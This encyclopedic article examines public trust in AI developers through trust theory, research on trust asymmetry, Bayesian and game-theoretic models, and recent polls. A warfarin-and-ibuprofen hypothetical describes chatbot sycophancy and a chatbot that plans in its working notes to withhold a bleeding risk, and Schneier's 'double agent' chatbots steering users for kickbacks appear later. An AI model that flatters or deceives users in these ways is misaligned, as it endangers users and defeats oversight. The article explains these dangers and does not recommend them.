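# Public trust in AI developers, and what happens to it when AI systems are found to mislead

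## What it means to trust an AI developer, and the ways people can be misled

Public trust in AI developers is the willingness of people outside the AI industry to depend on the companies that build and release advanced AI models. The best known include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and most people encounter their models through chatbots, programs that answer questions in ordinary language. Two common claims in AI policy are that the public will accept advanced AI only if it trusts these companies, and that people withdraw this trust once they learn that a system or its maker has misled them. By many accounts, they withdraw it faster than they gave it. Some policymakers also want people to trust the technology itself. In *In AI We Trust*, the philosopher Mark Ryan (2020) disagrees with the European Commission's High-level Expert Group on AI, whose 2019 ethics guidelines made it a goal to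 establish a relationship of trust with AI.

People use the word "trust" for several different attitudes. Someone can use a chatbot every day and think its maker is dishonest, or admire the maker and still want the law to keep its products out of schools. Whether trust matters for acceptance depends a good deal on which of these attitudes a researcher has measured.

### Trust and its grounds

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), a management research paper, gives a widely used definition of trust. Trust is one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions because it expects the other to do something important to it, whether or not it can monitor or control the other. This definition distinguishes trust from cooperation, predictability and risk-taking in general. An employee may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful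 manager would punish the colleague for harming him, which leaves the employee barely vulnerable. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but employees are unwilling to make themselves vulnerable by bringing him any. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain, but this is not trust because the weather is not a party in a relationship.

In this model, trust has three grounds: ability, integrity and benevolence. Ability is skill within a particular domain, so a company that trains impressive models may still be bad at keeping their medical advice accurate. Integrity means holding to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable, and people judge it largely by whether words and deeds match. A firm that puts profit above all else follows a principle, but someone who rejects that principle won't credit the firm with integrity. Benevolence is the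 wish to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit in it. This ground is hard to apply to a company, and some of the disputes below are about whether a company can be benevolent at all.

All three are perceptions. Trustworthiness, by contrast, consists of the qualities that would justify trust, which a company has or lacks regardless of what people think of it.

Mayer and colleagues also describe how trust leads to action. A person starts with a general propensity to trust and adds a judgement of the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. The person acts only if the resulting trust exceeds the risk they see in the situation, and the outcome informs their next judgement of those three qualities. Two people with equal trust in a chatbot may therefore behave differently if one wants a recipe and the other wants a drug dosage. Acting on a system's output is reliance,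 which can occur without trust, for instance when an employer requires staff to use the system.

*The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management* (Mayer and Davis, 1999) tested some of the 1995 model's propositions over 14 months in a workplace. Trust in top management rose after the introduction of an appraisal system that employees found more acceptable, and perceived ability, benevolence and integrity statistically accounted for the link. This gives the model some support, but the employees were judging managers at their own workplace, and the public has no such tie to an AI company. The model was also meant only for one specific party trusting another inside an organisation, so its terms can be applied to AI companies more safely than its predictions. Still, its prediction that integrity should matter most early in a relationship, before the trusting person has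 seen much sign of goodwill, is worth keeping in mind. If that holds for companies, it should hold for AI developers in particular, since few people have had any dealings with them beyond the product.

### Whom people trust, and what they accept

The question "do you trust AI?" can refer to at least three things: the system, the company that built it, and the regulators and independent experts who check both. A hospital doctor might find a diagnostic program accurate, distrust its vendor with patient records, and trust the agency that licensed it. These attitudes also influence one another. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that people's views of the parties around a system shape how trustworthy they think the system is, and that users' trust is not guaranteed to match the system's real quality. Researchers call trust that does match calibrated trust. *How do we assess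 the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) treats accurate assessment by outsiders as a crucial goal alongside trustworthy design. Spillover is the spread of distrust from one system or company to others, or to the whole technology.

Even when it is clear who or what is being trusted, Mayer and colleagues argue that we must also ask "trust them to do what?" People may have good reason to trust a developer to keep its software running tomorrow, but much less reason to trust the developer to report its own failures.

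The word "acceptance" is just as loose, and can mean using AI oneself, tolerating its use by others, or supporting rules that permit it. Someone who drafts letters with a chatbot may object when a benefits office uses one to decide claims, and may vote for a party that promises to ban the practice. Others may never use AI but favour permissive rules because they expect economic growth. Use is an especially poor sign of trust. In *AI and Trust*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025) points out that people often depend on powerful institutions, such as the local police, because they have no alternative. He prefers to say that people "entrust" themselves to these institutions, and he expects them to do the same with AI. If he is right, adoption could rise for years while trust in AI developers stayed flat or fell.

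### One wrong answer, five explanations

Suppose a man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore back, and the chatbot says the combination is safe. In fact, ibuprofen raises the risk of serious bleeding in people on warfarin. The answer has misled him, in the broad sense of causing him to believe something false. Whom he should now distrust depends on how the falsehood arose, but he can't tell that from the answer, which would read the same in every case.

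It may have been an honest error. A chatbot composes text from statistical patterns in its training data, and it can produce a fluent falsehood without any intent to deceive, which engineers call hallucination. A breach of trust that people attribute to inability is called a competence violation. The man has reason to doubt the chatbot on drug interactions, and probably on related medical questions, but little reason to doubt its French grammar. He has learned that the product is flawed, but he has no new reason to doubt the developer's honesty, provided that it had warned of such errors.

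Suppose the man had mentioned in his question that he took the two drugs together last year, felt fine, and hoped to do it again. When he repeats the question in neutral words, the chatbot warns him of the bleeding risk. The system had the correct information the first time, but its answer leaned towards what he wanted to hear. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and raters tend to favour answers that agree with them, so training can make chatbots more agreeable but less accurate. This learned flattery is called sycophancy. The man should be most wary of it when he has revealed a preference, as he will have on most subjects he cares about. A developer that had not noticed the sycophancy made a technical mistake, but one that had measured it and left it in place because flattered users come back failed in benevolence, because it put revenue ahead of his health.

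A system or company deceives people when it misleads them in a way that serves its own aims. A system need not be conscious to do this. Suppose that training had rewarded this chatbot for closing conversations without referring anyone to a pharmacist, and that in the working notes it generated before answering, it identified the bleeding risk and then planned to omit it. (Sycophancy can be hard to distinguish from deception, since approval can itself be an aim, but evidence of planning like this would make a case count as deception.) People should then distrust the chatbot well beyond medicine. If it withholds what it has worked out whenever that serves a goal, its answers on any subject are suspect, and so is its behaviour in the safety tests that developers and regulators use to judge it. The developer's fault here is poor control, because it released a product without knowing what aims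 the training had produced. Its honesty comes into question only if someone at the company had read the notes.

In another version, the chatbot made an ordinary error, but the man consulted it only because the developer's advertisements promised the reliability of a pharmacist. The developer's internal tests had found frequent mistakes on drug interactions, so the company had already misled him before he used the chatbot. People will see this as dishonesty or broken principle, which makes it an integrity violation. It gives him reason to doubt the company's claims about all its products, even the good ones, though he could sensibly keep using the French tutor.

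A developer can also mislead people by staying silent, without making a false statement that anyone could quote. In the man's case, the developer might have received reports of this exact mistake, not fixed it, and left it out of the system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, limits and risks at release. He had taken the absence of a warning as a sign that there was nothing to warn about, and he could no longer make that inference about anything the company sells. If a regulator had the same reports and withheld them, he would have reason to distrust the regulator too. A developer that had never tested for the mistake would have concealed nothing, though one that avoids testing so as to have nothing to report is not much better than one that conceals. How the news comes out may also matter. Disclosure is a party's own statement about its capabilities, limits,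 risks, intentions or failures, while exposure is the same information made public by someone else, such as a journalist or a former employee.

These explanations can overlap, and new context can shift the blame. Mayer and colleagues describe a middle manager whose decision contradicts his earlier ones. Employees question his integrity until they learn that the order came from above. Similarly, the man might discover that a pharmacy chain had altered the chatbot's instructions before offering it to customers. In their model, how a bad outcome lowers trust depends on what people blame it on, so the attribution matters as much as the harm. Yet the man can rarely make the attribution himself. He could reword his question, which might reveal sycophancy, but he has no other way to tell the five cases apart. The evidence is in training records, internal tests and company correspondence, and he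 has to rely on others to tell him what they contain.

### Whether more trust is the right aim

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* that people should place and refuse trust intelligently, and that more trust is not an intelligent aim. Bernard Madoff's clients, for example, trusted him and were defrauded. Opinion polls give people little help in deciding whom to trust. O'Neill explains why in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, using a 2007 British poll in which 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists. These figures record attitudes to a type of person and give no evidence about whether a particular doctor deserves belief. Mistrust can also be misplaced. Some parents refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and exposed their children to the greater danger of the disease.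 By this standard, a developer does not serve the public by winning its trust with warm advertising.

Placing trust well takes evidence, which O'Neill admits is scarce. The untrustworthy have to hide what they are, and institutions publish reports that lay readers cannot follow. She observes that two or three decades of ever stricter accountability coincided with polls that mostly showed falling trust. Her aim is sound, but it doesn't tell the man with the sore back how to achieve it. She suggests using indirect evidence. A shopper who knows nothing about computers can still judge a brand and a guarantee, and an audit can provide similar evidence about an institution. An audit helps only if the auditor deserves trust and reports in terms that a non-expert can use.

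Ryan objects to the idea of trusting a machine. He sorts philosophers' accounts of trust into three families. Rational accounts treat trust as a prediction about behaviour, affective accounts add an expectation of goodwill, and normative accounts add that the trusted party ought to come through and is answerable if it does not. In his view, AI satisfies the rational account because it can inspire confidence, be competent, and leave people vulnerable to it. It fails the other two because it feels nothing towards its users and cannot bear responsibility. Ryan denies that the rational account describes trust. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats women on his staff decently only because he fears legal sanctions. The women may rely on him, but they would be wrong to trust him. Ryan compares AI to a lift, which can disappoint people by breaking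 down but cannot betray them. He also worries that calling AI trustworthy invites companies to avoid blame, for example when a carmaker's automated vehicle crashes.

Joanna Bryson (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, reaches a similar conclusion through an engineering argument. She argues that trust is a relationship between peers and that nobody should need to trust software, because companies can test a system, log how they built it and keep records of what it does. She uses driverless cars as her model. After every fatality up to that time, she wrote, the world knew within a week what the car had perceived and why it acted as it did, and the companies were held to account.

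Several philosophers resist the ban on trusting machines. Ryan reports Mark Coeckelbergh's view that people extend a "quasi-trust" to machines that appear to them as social others, and answers that such trust is misplaced. Even if he is right, misplaced trust still affects behaviour, so anyone studying public reactions has to measure it. *'Trusting-to' and 'trusting-as'* (2022) argues that trust has no built-in requirement about motives. Whether a motive matters depends on the relationship, specifically on what one trusts the other party *as*. On that view, a person might trust a chatbot as a reference tool and expect no goodwill from it. Much of this disagreement seems to be about what the word "trust" means. But there is also a substantive question about who answers for the harm, and Ryan and Bryson have the stronger position on it, since a chatbot cannot pay damages or care about losing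 its reputation.

Bryson's confidence in records is less convincing for chatbots than for cars, because a saved conversation preserves the false answer about ibuprofen without explaining why a trained network produced it. Even good records need someone to interpret them, and the public then has to trust that person. Bryson might accept this, since she ends by asking for more trustworthy institutions.

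Schneier worries that people confuse two kinds of trust. Interpersonal trust is confidence in a friend's character, while social trust is confidence that strangers and services will behave predictably, which depends on laws and security technology. People rely on the first when they ask a friend to carry a parcel across town, and on the second when they pay the post office to do it. Schneier argues that people already mistake companies for friends, and that chatbots will make this worse because they converse in natural language and will come to know their users intimately. They may also act as "double agents", for example by recommending a hotel because their maker took a kickback rather than because it is the best deal.

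Schneier's social trust is close to what Mayer and colleagues call predictability, which they do not count as trust. If law makes a company safe to deal with, people can accept its products without any opinion of its character, and the effort that goes into winning their trust might do more good if it went into enforcement. But Mayer and colleagues add that under strong controls, people may see good conduct as mere compliance, so trust in the company itself has less chance to grow.

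The distinction between friend and service is also less clear than Schneier suggests, because some professionals charge for their work and still have a legal duty to put the client's interests first. *AI and Trust* (Schneier, 2024), an earlier version of the argument, proposed this fiduciary duty for companies that control AI systems. If the duty were in force, a user who expected loyalty from a chatbot's maker would not be making a category error, since the law would back that expectation. Without it, users depend entirely on regulators, and Schneier concedes that governments already struggle to regulate corporations. A user may understand that the chatbot is a service and still have no way of finding out about the kickback.

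## Theories of how trust grows and why it is lost faster

The psychologist Paul Slovic's asymmetry principle holds that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993), he wrote that trust "can be destroyed in an instant by a single mishap or mistake". Writers on risk cite the principle widely, but later tests support it only for some kinds of news and some industries.

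### Slovic's survey and his explanation

Slovic's evidence came from a 1992 survey about a fictitious nuclear power plant. Respondents read 45 pieces of hypothetical news, for example that the plant kept good records or that an official had lied to the government, and rated how much each would raise or lower their trust in the plant's management. They rated each event as though it were the only one, according to the survey's archived description, *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (Slovic, 1998). Slovic published only the share of people who chose the most extreme answers. *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) uses the full data from about a hundred respondents. On a scale that ran to seven points in each direction, bad news lowered trust by an average of 4.73 points and good news raised it by an average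 of 3.07.

Slovic thought that bad events affect trust more than good ones for several reasons. Bad events are more visible because they tend to be definite incidents, such as an accident or a lie, while good events are less clearly defined. He asked, for example, how many positive events there are in one day of safe operation at a nuclear plant. People also give bad news more weight once they notice it, and they believe it more readily. Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich later found that people trusted messages that a food colouring was harmful more than messages that it was safe.

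The survey has limits. Respondents predicted their own reactions to imaginary news in a single sitting, so their answers indicate how much one event might matter but not how long trust takes to return. The good and bad news items also differ in seriousness. It is hard to think of good news about a plant that would match the bad news of employees drunk on the job, because everyone expects employees to be sober. The effects also varied widely within the good and bad news. News that the plant gave nothing to local charities did little harm, while the most effective good news was that a local board had the authority to close the plant. Mayer and colleagues had suggested that strong controls leave trust less room to grow, but these respondents said that this control would increase their trust in the managers.

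Studies that used other methods found a similar imbalance. Conchie and Burns (2008), in *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations*, surveyed 393 student nurses and found that open communication about risks at work raised trust less than its absence lowered it. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), participants rated their trust in a robot as they worked with it. Their average rating rose 11.2 points, from 65.3 to 76.5, when the robot delivered materials successfully, then fell 19.5 points, to 57.0, when it failed. The robot also displayed a happy face after its success, which may have inflated the gain.

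### News that breaks the pattern

The asymmetry between good and bad news depends partly on whether the news describes a single event or a standing policy. White and Eiser (2005), in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, sorted Slovic's items into events, such as an accident, and policies, such as careful selection and training of staff, and found a weaker asymmetry for policies. They then wrote new items that separated the two more clearly and tested them on about three dozen people. Good events raised trust in nuclear managers by 0.83 points and bad events lowered it by 1.55, while good policies raised it by 1.69 and bad policies lowered it by 1.68. When the news was about drug companies, good policies changed trust more than bad ones.

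White and Eiser's explanation is that a policy is better evidence of what managers are like than one good deed, because it governs their conduct on many occasions. If the same holds for AI developers, a company would gain more trust from adopting a binding rule to publish its failed safety tests than from publishing one failed test, provided people believed it would follow the rule.

Trust also depends on what kind of mistake a company makes and whether the company hides it. *Marginal Trust in Risk Managers* (White and Eiser, 2006) uses a scheme from the study of perception to classify a manager's decisions about whether a plant is in danger. The manager can raise a justified alarm, raise a false one, miss a real danger, or correctly judge that all is well. The manager can be open about each decision or conceal it, which makes eight kinds of event. In the nuclear version of the study, with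 64 respondents, openness raised trust by an average of 0.22 points and concealment lowered it by 0.80. Whether the manager had judged the danger correctly made no significant difference overall.

The main reason was that an open false alarm increased trust more than an open, justified alarm did. People seem to have taken the false alarm as a sign that the managers would rather be embarrassed than put anyone at risk. Trust fell heavily only when managers missed a danger and then covered it up. It fell much less when they admitted ignoring corrosion in a storage tank that went on to leak toxic material. Ignoring the corrosion might be only a competence violation, but hiding the leak would be an integrity violation as well. These results don't show that a developer can keep raising false alarms about its models without losing trust. Eiser and White point out that the boy who cried wolf was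 believed at first, and each of their respondents judged only single events.

A follow-up experiment tested whether distrust of one doctor spreads to others. After reading that a doctor had wrongly judged a situation to be safe, people trusted that doctor considerably less and doctors in general somewhat less. Perhaps people will also hold one AI company's concealment against its competitors, although they may find it easier to tell two companies apart than two anonymous doctors.

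### How existing attitudes filter news

Many of Slovic's respondents probably disliked nuclear power before they read about his plant, so the bad news may have affected them more because it confirmed what they already believed. Psychologists call this a confirmatory bias, unlike a negativity bias, which would make bad news more powerful for everyone.

Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, tried to separate the effect of bad news from that of prior beliefs by studying how 396 people in Britain responded to events concerning genetically modified food. Overall, bad news had a larger effect than good news. But people with clear views for or against the technology interpreted events in line with those views, and bad news had a distinctly larger effect only among people in the middle. This matters because companies and campaigners usually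 most want to persuade the undecided.

*New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) describes two surveys on the nuclear and food industries, which found that people's trust after reading news depended on both the type of news and their existing trust. People who distrusted an industry reported less trust than others after good news as well as bad. Those who distrusted nuclear power also found bad news more informative than good news. Eiser and White report that this asymmetry reversed for products that people liked. Good news about vitamins in food tended to have a larger effect than bad news, while bad news about colourings had the larger effect only among people who already opposed them.

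Nearly all of this evidence concerns hypothetical news, but one study happened to span a real disaster. Eiser and two colleagues mailed out a survey about nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl accident of 1986 and contacted the same people again afterwards. Opposition had grown, both to a plant about 16 kilometres from the respondents and to new plants anywhere, but the shift was modest, and people's earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones well. However, the study measured attitudes to a technology, and the accident happened in another country under another government. Local managers might have lost far more trust if the failure had been theirs.

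How much trust an AI developer loses after a deception should depend on how people saw the developer beforehand. People who admire the company may change their views little because they can dismiss the deception as an exception, and so may people who expected it. People who had not made up their minds should change their views the most.

### An illustration with Bayes' rule

Even without the biases above, an asymmetry between gaining and losing trust follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. In its simplest form, the rule multiplies the odds that a claim is true by how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration.

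Suppose someone thinks there is a 0.8 chance that a developer is honest. Each month, the chance that a deception by the developer comes to light is 0.2 if the developer is dishonest and 0.01 if it is honest, because even an honest developer may employ a dishonest manager or face a false accusation that people believe. The odds of honesty start at 4 to 1. A discovery is 20 times as likely if the developer is dishonest, so it divides those odds by 20. The new odds are 1 to 5, which lowers the person's estimate of the chance that the developer is honest from 0.8 to about 0.17.

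A clean month is weak evidence by comparison. Its probability is 0.99 if the company is honest and 0.80 if it is not, so it multiplies the odds of honesty by only about 1.24. Before the discovery, one clean month would have raised the belief from 0.80 to 0.83. Afterwards, it takes fifteen clean months to bring the belief back above 0.80. The person applies the same rule to good and bad evidence, but recovery is slow because most months are clean whether or not the company is honest.

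How slow it is depends on how often deceptions come to light:

| Monthly chance of discovery if honest | Monthly chance if dishonest | Belief after one discovery | Clean months needed to return to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 62 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.17 | 15 |
| 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.17 | 7 |

Trust falls by the same amount in every row because a discovery of deception is always twenty times as likely at a dishonest company as at an honest one. Trust recovers faster where checks are stronger, because a year without a scandal is then better evidence of honesty. Where checks are weak, a dishonest company also goes years without a scandal, so an honest one can't prove itself by having none. An honest company that has lost people's trust therefore has a reason to want checks that find deception more often.

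An honest company has a further reason to want those checks to be accurate. In the table, as detection improves, an honest company is also caught out more often, from once in 400 months on average in the top row to once in 50 in the bottom row. Suppose instead that checks improve only at catching dishonest companies, so that the monthly chance of a discovery is 0.01 for an honest company and 0.4 for a dishonest one. A discovery then cuts the belief that the company is honest further, to about 0.09, but 8 clean months are enough to repair it.

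By the same arithmetic, an ordinary error like the one about ibuprofen barely changes the odds that a company is honest if honest and dishonest companies are about equally likely to make it.

Some evidence suggests that people learn most from the most informative outcomes. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge over 50 rounds whether an AI system had correctly counted coloured dots, based only on the confidence it reported. The system overstated its confidence for some participants and understated it for others. Both groups improved, with those who saw the overconfident system going from 55% to 87% correct judgements. In a learning model that Li and Steyvers fitted to the answers, trust changed more after errors if the system was overconfident, and more after successes if it was underconfident. A fixed bias towards bad news would not produce that reversal. But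 participants got feedback within seconds and could win a cent per correct answer, which is very different from judging whether a company has lied.

Trust also doesn't have to decline over time just because it falls sharply after each failure. In the illustration, the person starts with a 4.8% chance of losing 63 points of belief in the coming month and a 95.2% chance of gaining about 3, so the expected loss equals the expected gain. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) gave each failure 1.5 times the weight of a success and added up the gains and losses. Total losses were 53% of total gains for robots that were 30% reliable and 13% for those that were 90% reliable. Losses should be a smaller share for more reliable robots, since they fail less often, but the percentages themselves are harder to believe. If a robot fails 70% of the time, the weighting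 alone should make losses 3.5 times as large as gains, so some other rule in the simulation must have limited the losses.

The Bayesian illustration leaves out several things. It assumes a company is permanently honest or dishonest, although new management could change that. It ignores apologies and other attempts at repair, which experimenters have studied in the laboratory, and it counts a small exaggeration the same as a concealed danger. It also assumes that everyone accepts the news as true and agrees on what it implies. An admirer of the company who suspects the journalist of a grudge would divide the odds by much less than 20, which is one way to express the filtering that Poortinga and Pidgeon found. Finally, it keeps discovery rates fixed, although companies can hide things better once they know how people look for them.

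### Models in which users decide whether to check

A developer may also behave worse because nobody is checking. Evolutionary game theory can represent this. It assumes that people copy whoever is doing better, rather than work out their best move, and it tracks which strategies then spread through a population.

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users and AI developers who deal with each other repeatedly. It defines trust as checking less often, which an observer can measure. A developer either always builds safe systems, which costs more, or always builds unsafe ones. A user picks one of five strategies. The first two are always adopting the system without checking it and never adopting it. The other three begin with adopting and checking. A tit-for-tat user checks every round and keeps adopting only if the developer behaved well in the last one. A trusting user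 does the same until the developer has been safe for three rounds in a row, then adopts regardless and checks about one round in four. A distrustful user stops adopting after three unsafe rounds and then checks occasionally to see whether the developer has improved.

In most of the simulations, a safe system is worth 4 to the user, an unsafe one does harm worth 0.8, and each adoption brings the developer 4. Safety costs the developer 0.5. If the penalty for unsafe systems is 0.1 and each check costs the user 0.5, the formulas of Bashir and colleagues give these average payoffs per round over a ten-round relationship:

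| User's strategy | User's payoff, safe developer | User's payoff, unsafe developer | Safe developer's payoff | Unsafe developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopt | 4.00 | −0.80 | 3.50 | 3.90 |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3.50 | −0.58 | 3.50 | 0.39 |
| Trusting | 3.76 | −0.58 | 3.50 | 0.39 |
| Distrustful | 3.50 | −0.32 | 3.50 | 0.39 |

The second column shows why users stop checking. When every developer is safe, checking only lowers a user's payoff, so users who never check do best. With these payoffs, constant checking beats blind adoption only if each check lowers the user's payoff by less than 0.72 times the chance that the developer is unsafe, where 0.72 is the harm that a checking user avoids by leaving early. A check is therefore worth less when developers behave better. For a user who thinks there is a 20% chance that the developer is unsafe,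 the limit is about 0.14 per check.

Developers exploit this once enough users have stopped checking. An unsafe developer earns 3.90 from a user who never checks but only 0.39 from each of the others, who leave after the first round. If everyone starts by adopting, cheating becomes more profitable than being safe when about 89% of users never check. Below that share, the users who still check protect everyone else at their own expense. A penalty larger than 0.5, the cost of safety to the developer, would remove the incentive to cheat even if nobody checked.

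Bashir and colleagues ran their model with the weak penalty of 0.1 and varied the cost of checking. When the cost was low, distrustful users became the most common type and developers made their AI safe. At 0.5, the population cycled as users grew careless, developers took advantage, and users became vigilant again. At 1, checking was so costly that blind adoption spread first. Developers then made unsafe AI, adoption collapsed, and the population stayed in a state where nobody used AI and nobody made it safe. That state is hard to leave because a developer with no customers gains nothing from paying for safety.

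Over the long run, the model settles into one of three states. People may shun unsafe systems, which requires that the systems do net harm. They may adopt unsafe systems widely, which can last if the systems are still worth having and the penalty is below the cost of safety. Or they may adopt safe systems widely, which lasts only if the penalty exceeds that cost. The second state is more worrying than people shunning unsafe systems. A chatbot that flatters its users may well be useful enough that they put up with it, and the developer would not be alerted to the problem by a fall in sales.

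In another version of the simulations, 100 users and 100 developers learned from their own experience instead of copying others. Safe development persisted at a checking cost of 1, declined at 1.5 and collapsed at 2. Because these users sometimes tried a strategy at random, a few were always checking. When they did this ten times as often, 56% of developers remained safe even at a cost of 2.

Bashir and colleagues conclude that checking must be easy enough for users to do some of it, that penalties must be meaningful, and that neither blind trust nor regulation is enough alone. Their equations support the conclusion about penalties more strongly than the one about checking. In the lasting state where systems are safe, no user checks them, and the penalty alone deters developers from making unsafe ones. Easy checking helps the population reach that state, but if the penalty is weak, the resulting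 safety is precarious, because careless users always do slightly better than careful ones while developers make safe systems.

Several of these results depend on generous assumptions. A simulated user who checks on a developer learns for certain whether it was safe, whereas the man with the sore back could question his chatbot all day without finding out why it misled him. Unless outside auditors or journalists do the work, a conclusive check would probably take most private users more time or money than the simulations allow for. The regulator appears only as a number in the payoffs, and unsafe developers are penalized even when no user has noticed anything wrong.

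The model also leaves out developers that behave well until people trust them and then begin to cheat. Against a trusting user who checks one round in four, such a developer could often cheat for several rounds without being caught, which is close to what people fear from a company with a good reputation. The model cannot distinguish people who have stopped checking because they trust the developer from those who have given up because checking is too burdensome. Bashir and colleagues count both as trust, though "trust" is a poor word for resignation.

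In related models, the overseers also have interests. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), the regulator is a third player that can choose whether to enforce the rules, and users may be able to see the regulator's reputation before they decide whether to trust a system. Language models made the choices in this study, so the results are at best a hint of what people would do.

*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds journalists and other commentators to the model, who can pay to investigate or just guess. If they report accurately on developers, users avoid the unsafe ones. If they report accurately on regulators instead, users adopt any system that a strict regulator oversees. Some of those systems may be unsafe, because the regulator punishes a developer only after people have begun to use its system. Users also turn down a safe system when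 its regulator is lax, so an honest developer loses sales.

Commentators in this model investigate only if the cost of doing so is lower than the chance that a guess would be wrong, multiplied by the sum of what their reputation would gain from a correct recommendation and lose from a wrong one. This holds only while users follow the advice. If users ignore it, a commentator who investigates still bears the cost but earns nothing, while one who guesses loses nothing.

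## Surveys of how far the public trusts AI developers

In American polls from 2025 and 2026, between 15% and 33% of respondents say they trust AI companies, technology leaders or businesses that use AI. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the polls name different parties and ask about different kinds of conduct. Pollsters have to ask people how they feel because they can't observe how often people check on a developer, as Bashir and colleagues could in their simulations. Many respondents have barely heard of the companies.

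### Three American surveys

Anthropic, the AI developer that makes the Claude models, paid for the largest survey, the Anthropic Public Record (Anthropic, 2026). The polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Of these, 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 19% for state and local government, 20% each for the federal government and international bodies, and 43% for independent experts.

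Anthropic's role is a reason for some care, because the company chose the questions and published the answers alongside its own policy proposals, which include mandatory independent safety testing. Its role probably does not cast doubt on this result, though, since a developer gains little by announcing that few people trust developers.

The sample is large enough that the margin of sampling error is only 0.6 points, but this margin does not account for any bias from drawing all respondents from YouGov's online panel. Even after weighting to match the population on state, age, gender, education and race, people who sign up for online surveys may be more comfortable with technology than other people.

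The other 85% includes people who answered "don't know" or skipped the question, so not all of them expressed distrust. The question is also more about power than about honesty. Someone may think a company is honest and still not want it to write the laws that govern it. When Anthropic asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47% put legal liability for AI companies among their top three choices, and 29% chose independent watchdogs with real power. About 6% of Americans used AI every day both for work and in their personal lives. They trusted AI companies more than other people did, but were no less likely to want government involvement (74%, compared with 71% overall).

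The Pew Research Center asked about the leaders of technology companies instead of the companies themselves. It surveyed 1,754 American adults between 16 and 23 November 2026, with a margin of error of 2.6 points, and 33% had confidence in these leaders to act in the public's best interest. This includes 4% who had a great deal of confidence and 29% who had a fair amount, while 45% had little and 22% had none. Pew describes the result as lower than for the other groups it asked about, but elected officials got 32%, which is effectively a tie. Business leaders got 38%, journalists 52% and the military 75%. *One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds* (2026), from the local news site FingerLakes1.com, gives the full results.

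Pew's sampling is more rigorous than YouGov's. Pew recruits its panel members by posting letters to a random sample of addresses, according to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), which describes another wave of the same panel that month. The address list covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, and Pew interviews some members by telephone. Even so, the cumulative response rate for that wave, after refusals and dropouts, was 3%. Pew's question is also less precise, since "technology company leaders" include the heads of social networks, phone makers and online shops.

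Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), part of its regular research with Bentley University, found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30% to 20%. Most businesses buy or rent their AI, so a respondent may have been thinking of a bank that uses AI to screen loan applications or a shop that has replaced its helpline with a chatbot. People can distrust the bank's motives and still think the underlying model is well made. The result is therefore only indirect evidence of trust in AI developers, although news reports often treat trust in business and trust in AI companies as the same thing.

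### Views of individual companies

People sometimes judge a company they can name more kindly than its industry. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives two sets of polling results from Morning Consult that differ in this way. Both use net scores, which are the percentage of people who trust something minus the percentage who distrust it.

On 6 May 2026, Morning Consult asked 1,048 American adults whom they trusted to use AI responsibly. AI companies had a net score of −14, which was better than large technology companies (−18) and the federal government (−28) but worse than healthcare providers (−1). Respondents trusted themselves most, at +16. AI companies scored +11 among people earning at least $100,000 and −22 among those earning under $50,000.

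Morning Consult also continuously surveys how far people trust individual brands to "do the right thing". Ten leading AI brands, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's Gemini, had an average net score of +8.5 in April 2026. The score was positive even though most people had no opinion. Across the brands in March and April, an average of 25% expressed trust, 17% expressed distrust, and 58% did not know. For Anthropic, 73% did not know. Meta AI, which carries the name of Facebook's owner, was the only brand on which more than two-thirds of respondents had an opinion, and 30% of all respondents distrusted it.

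A product category can also have a positive average and still rank poorly, because people trust most brands. When Morning Consult ranked 198 product categories by distrust among people who had heard of each brand, tobacco was the most distrusted and AI came tenth, just above social media.

The May survey gives some idea of why people hold these views. Morning Consult showed respondents a list of statements about American AI companies, some of which correspond roughly to the three grounds of trust in the model of Mayer and colleagues. On ability, 24% agreed that the companies were innovative and had impressive technology. On benevolence, 13% agreed that they were sincerely interested in limiting the harm their products might do. On integrity, 13% agreed that they were upfront about limitations and risks, while 33% agreed that they dismissed or downplayed legitimate concerns. So people were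 more willing to credit AI companies with skill than with good intentions or candour. But respondents who didn't endorse a statement did not necessarily reject it. Only 12% agreed that the companies' leaders were generally credible and trustworthy, and 28% agreed that untrustworthy people ran the companies, so at least 60% endorsed neither view.

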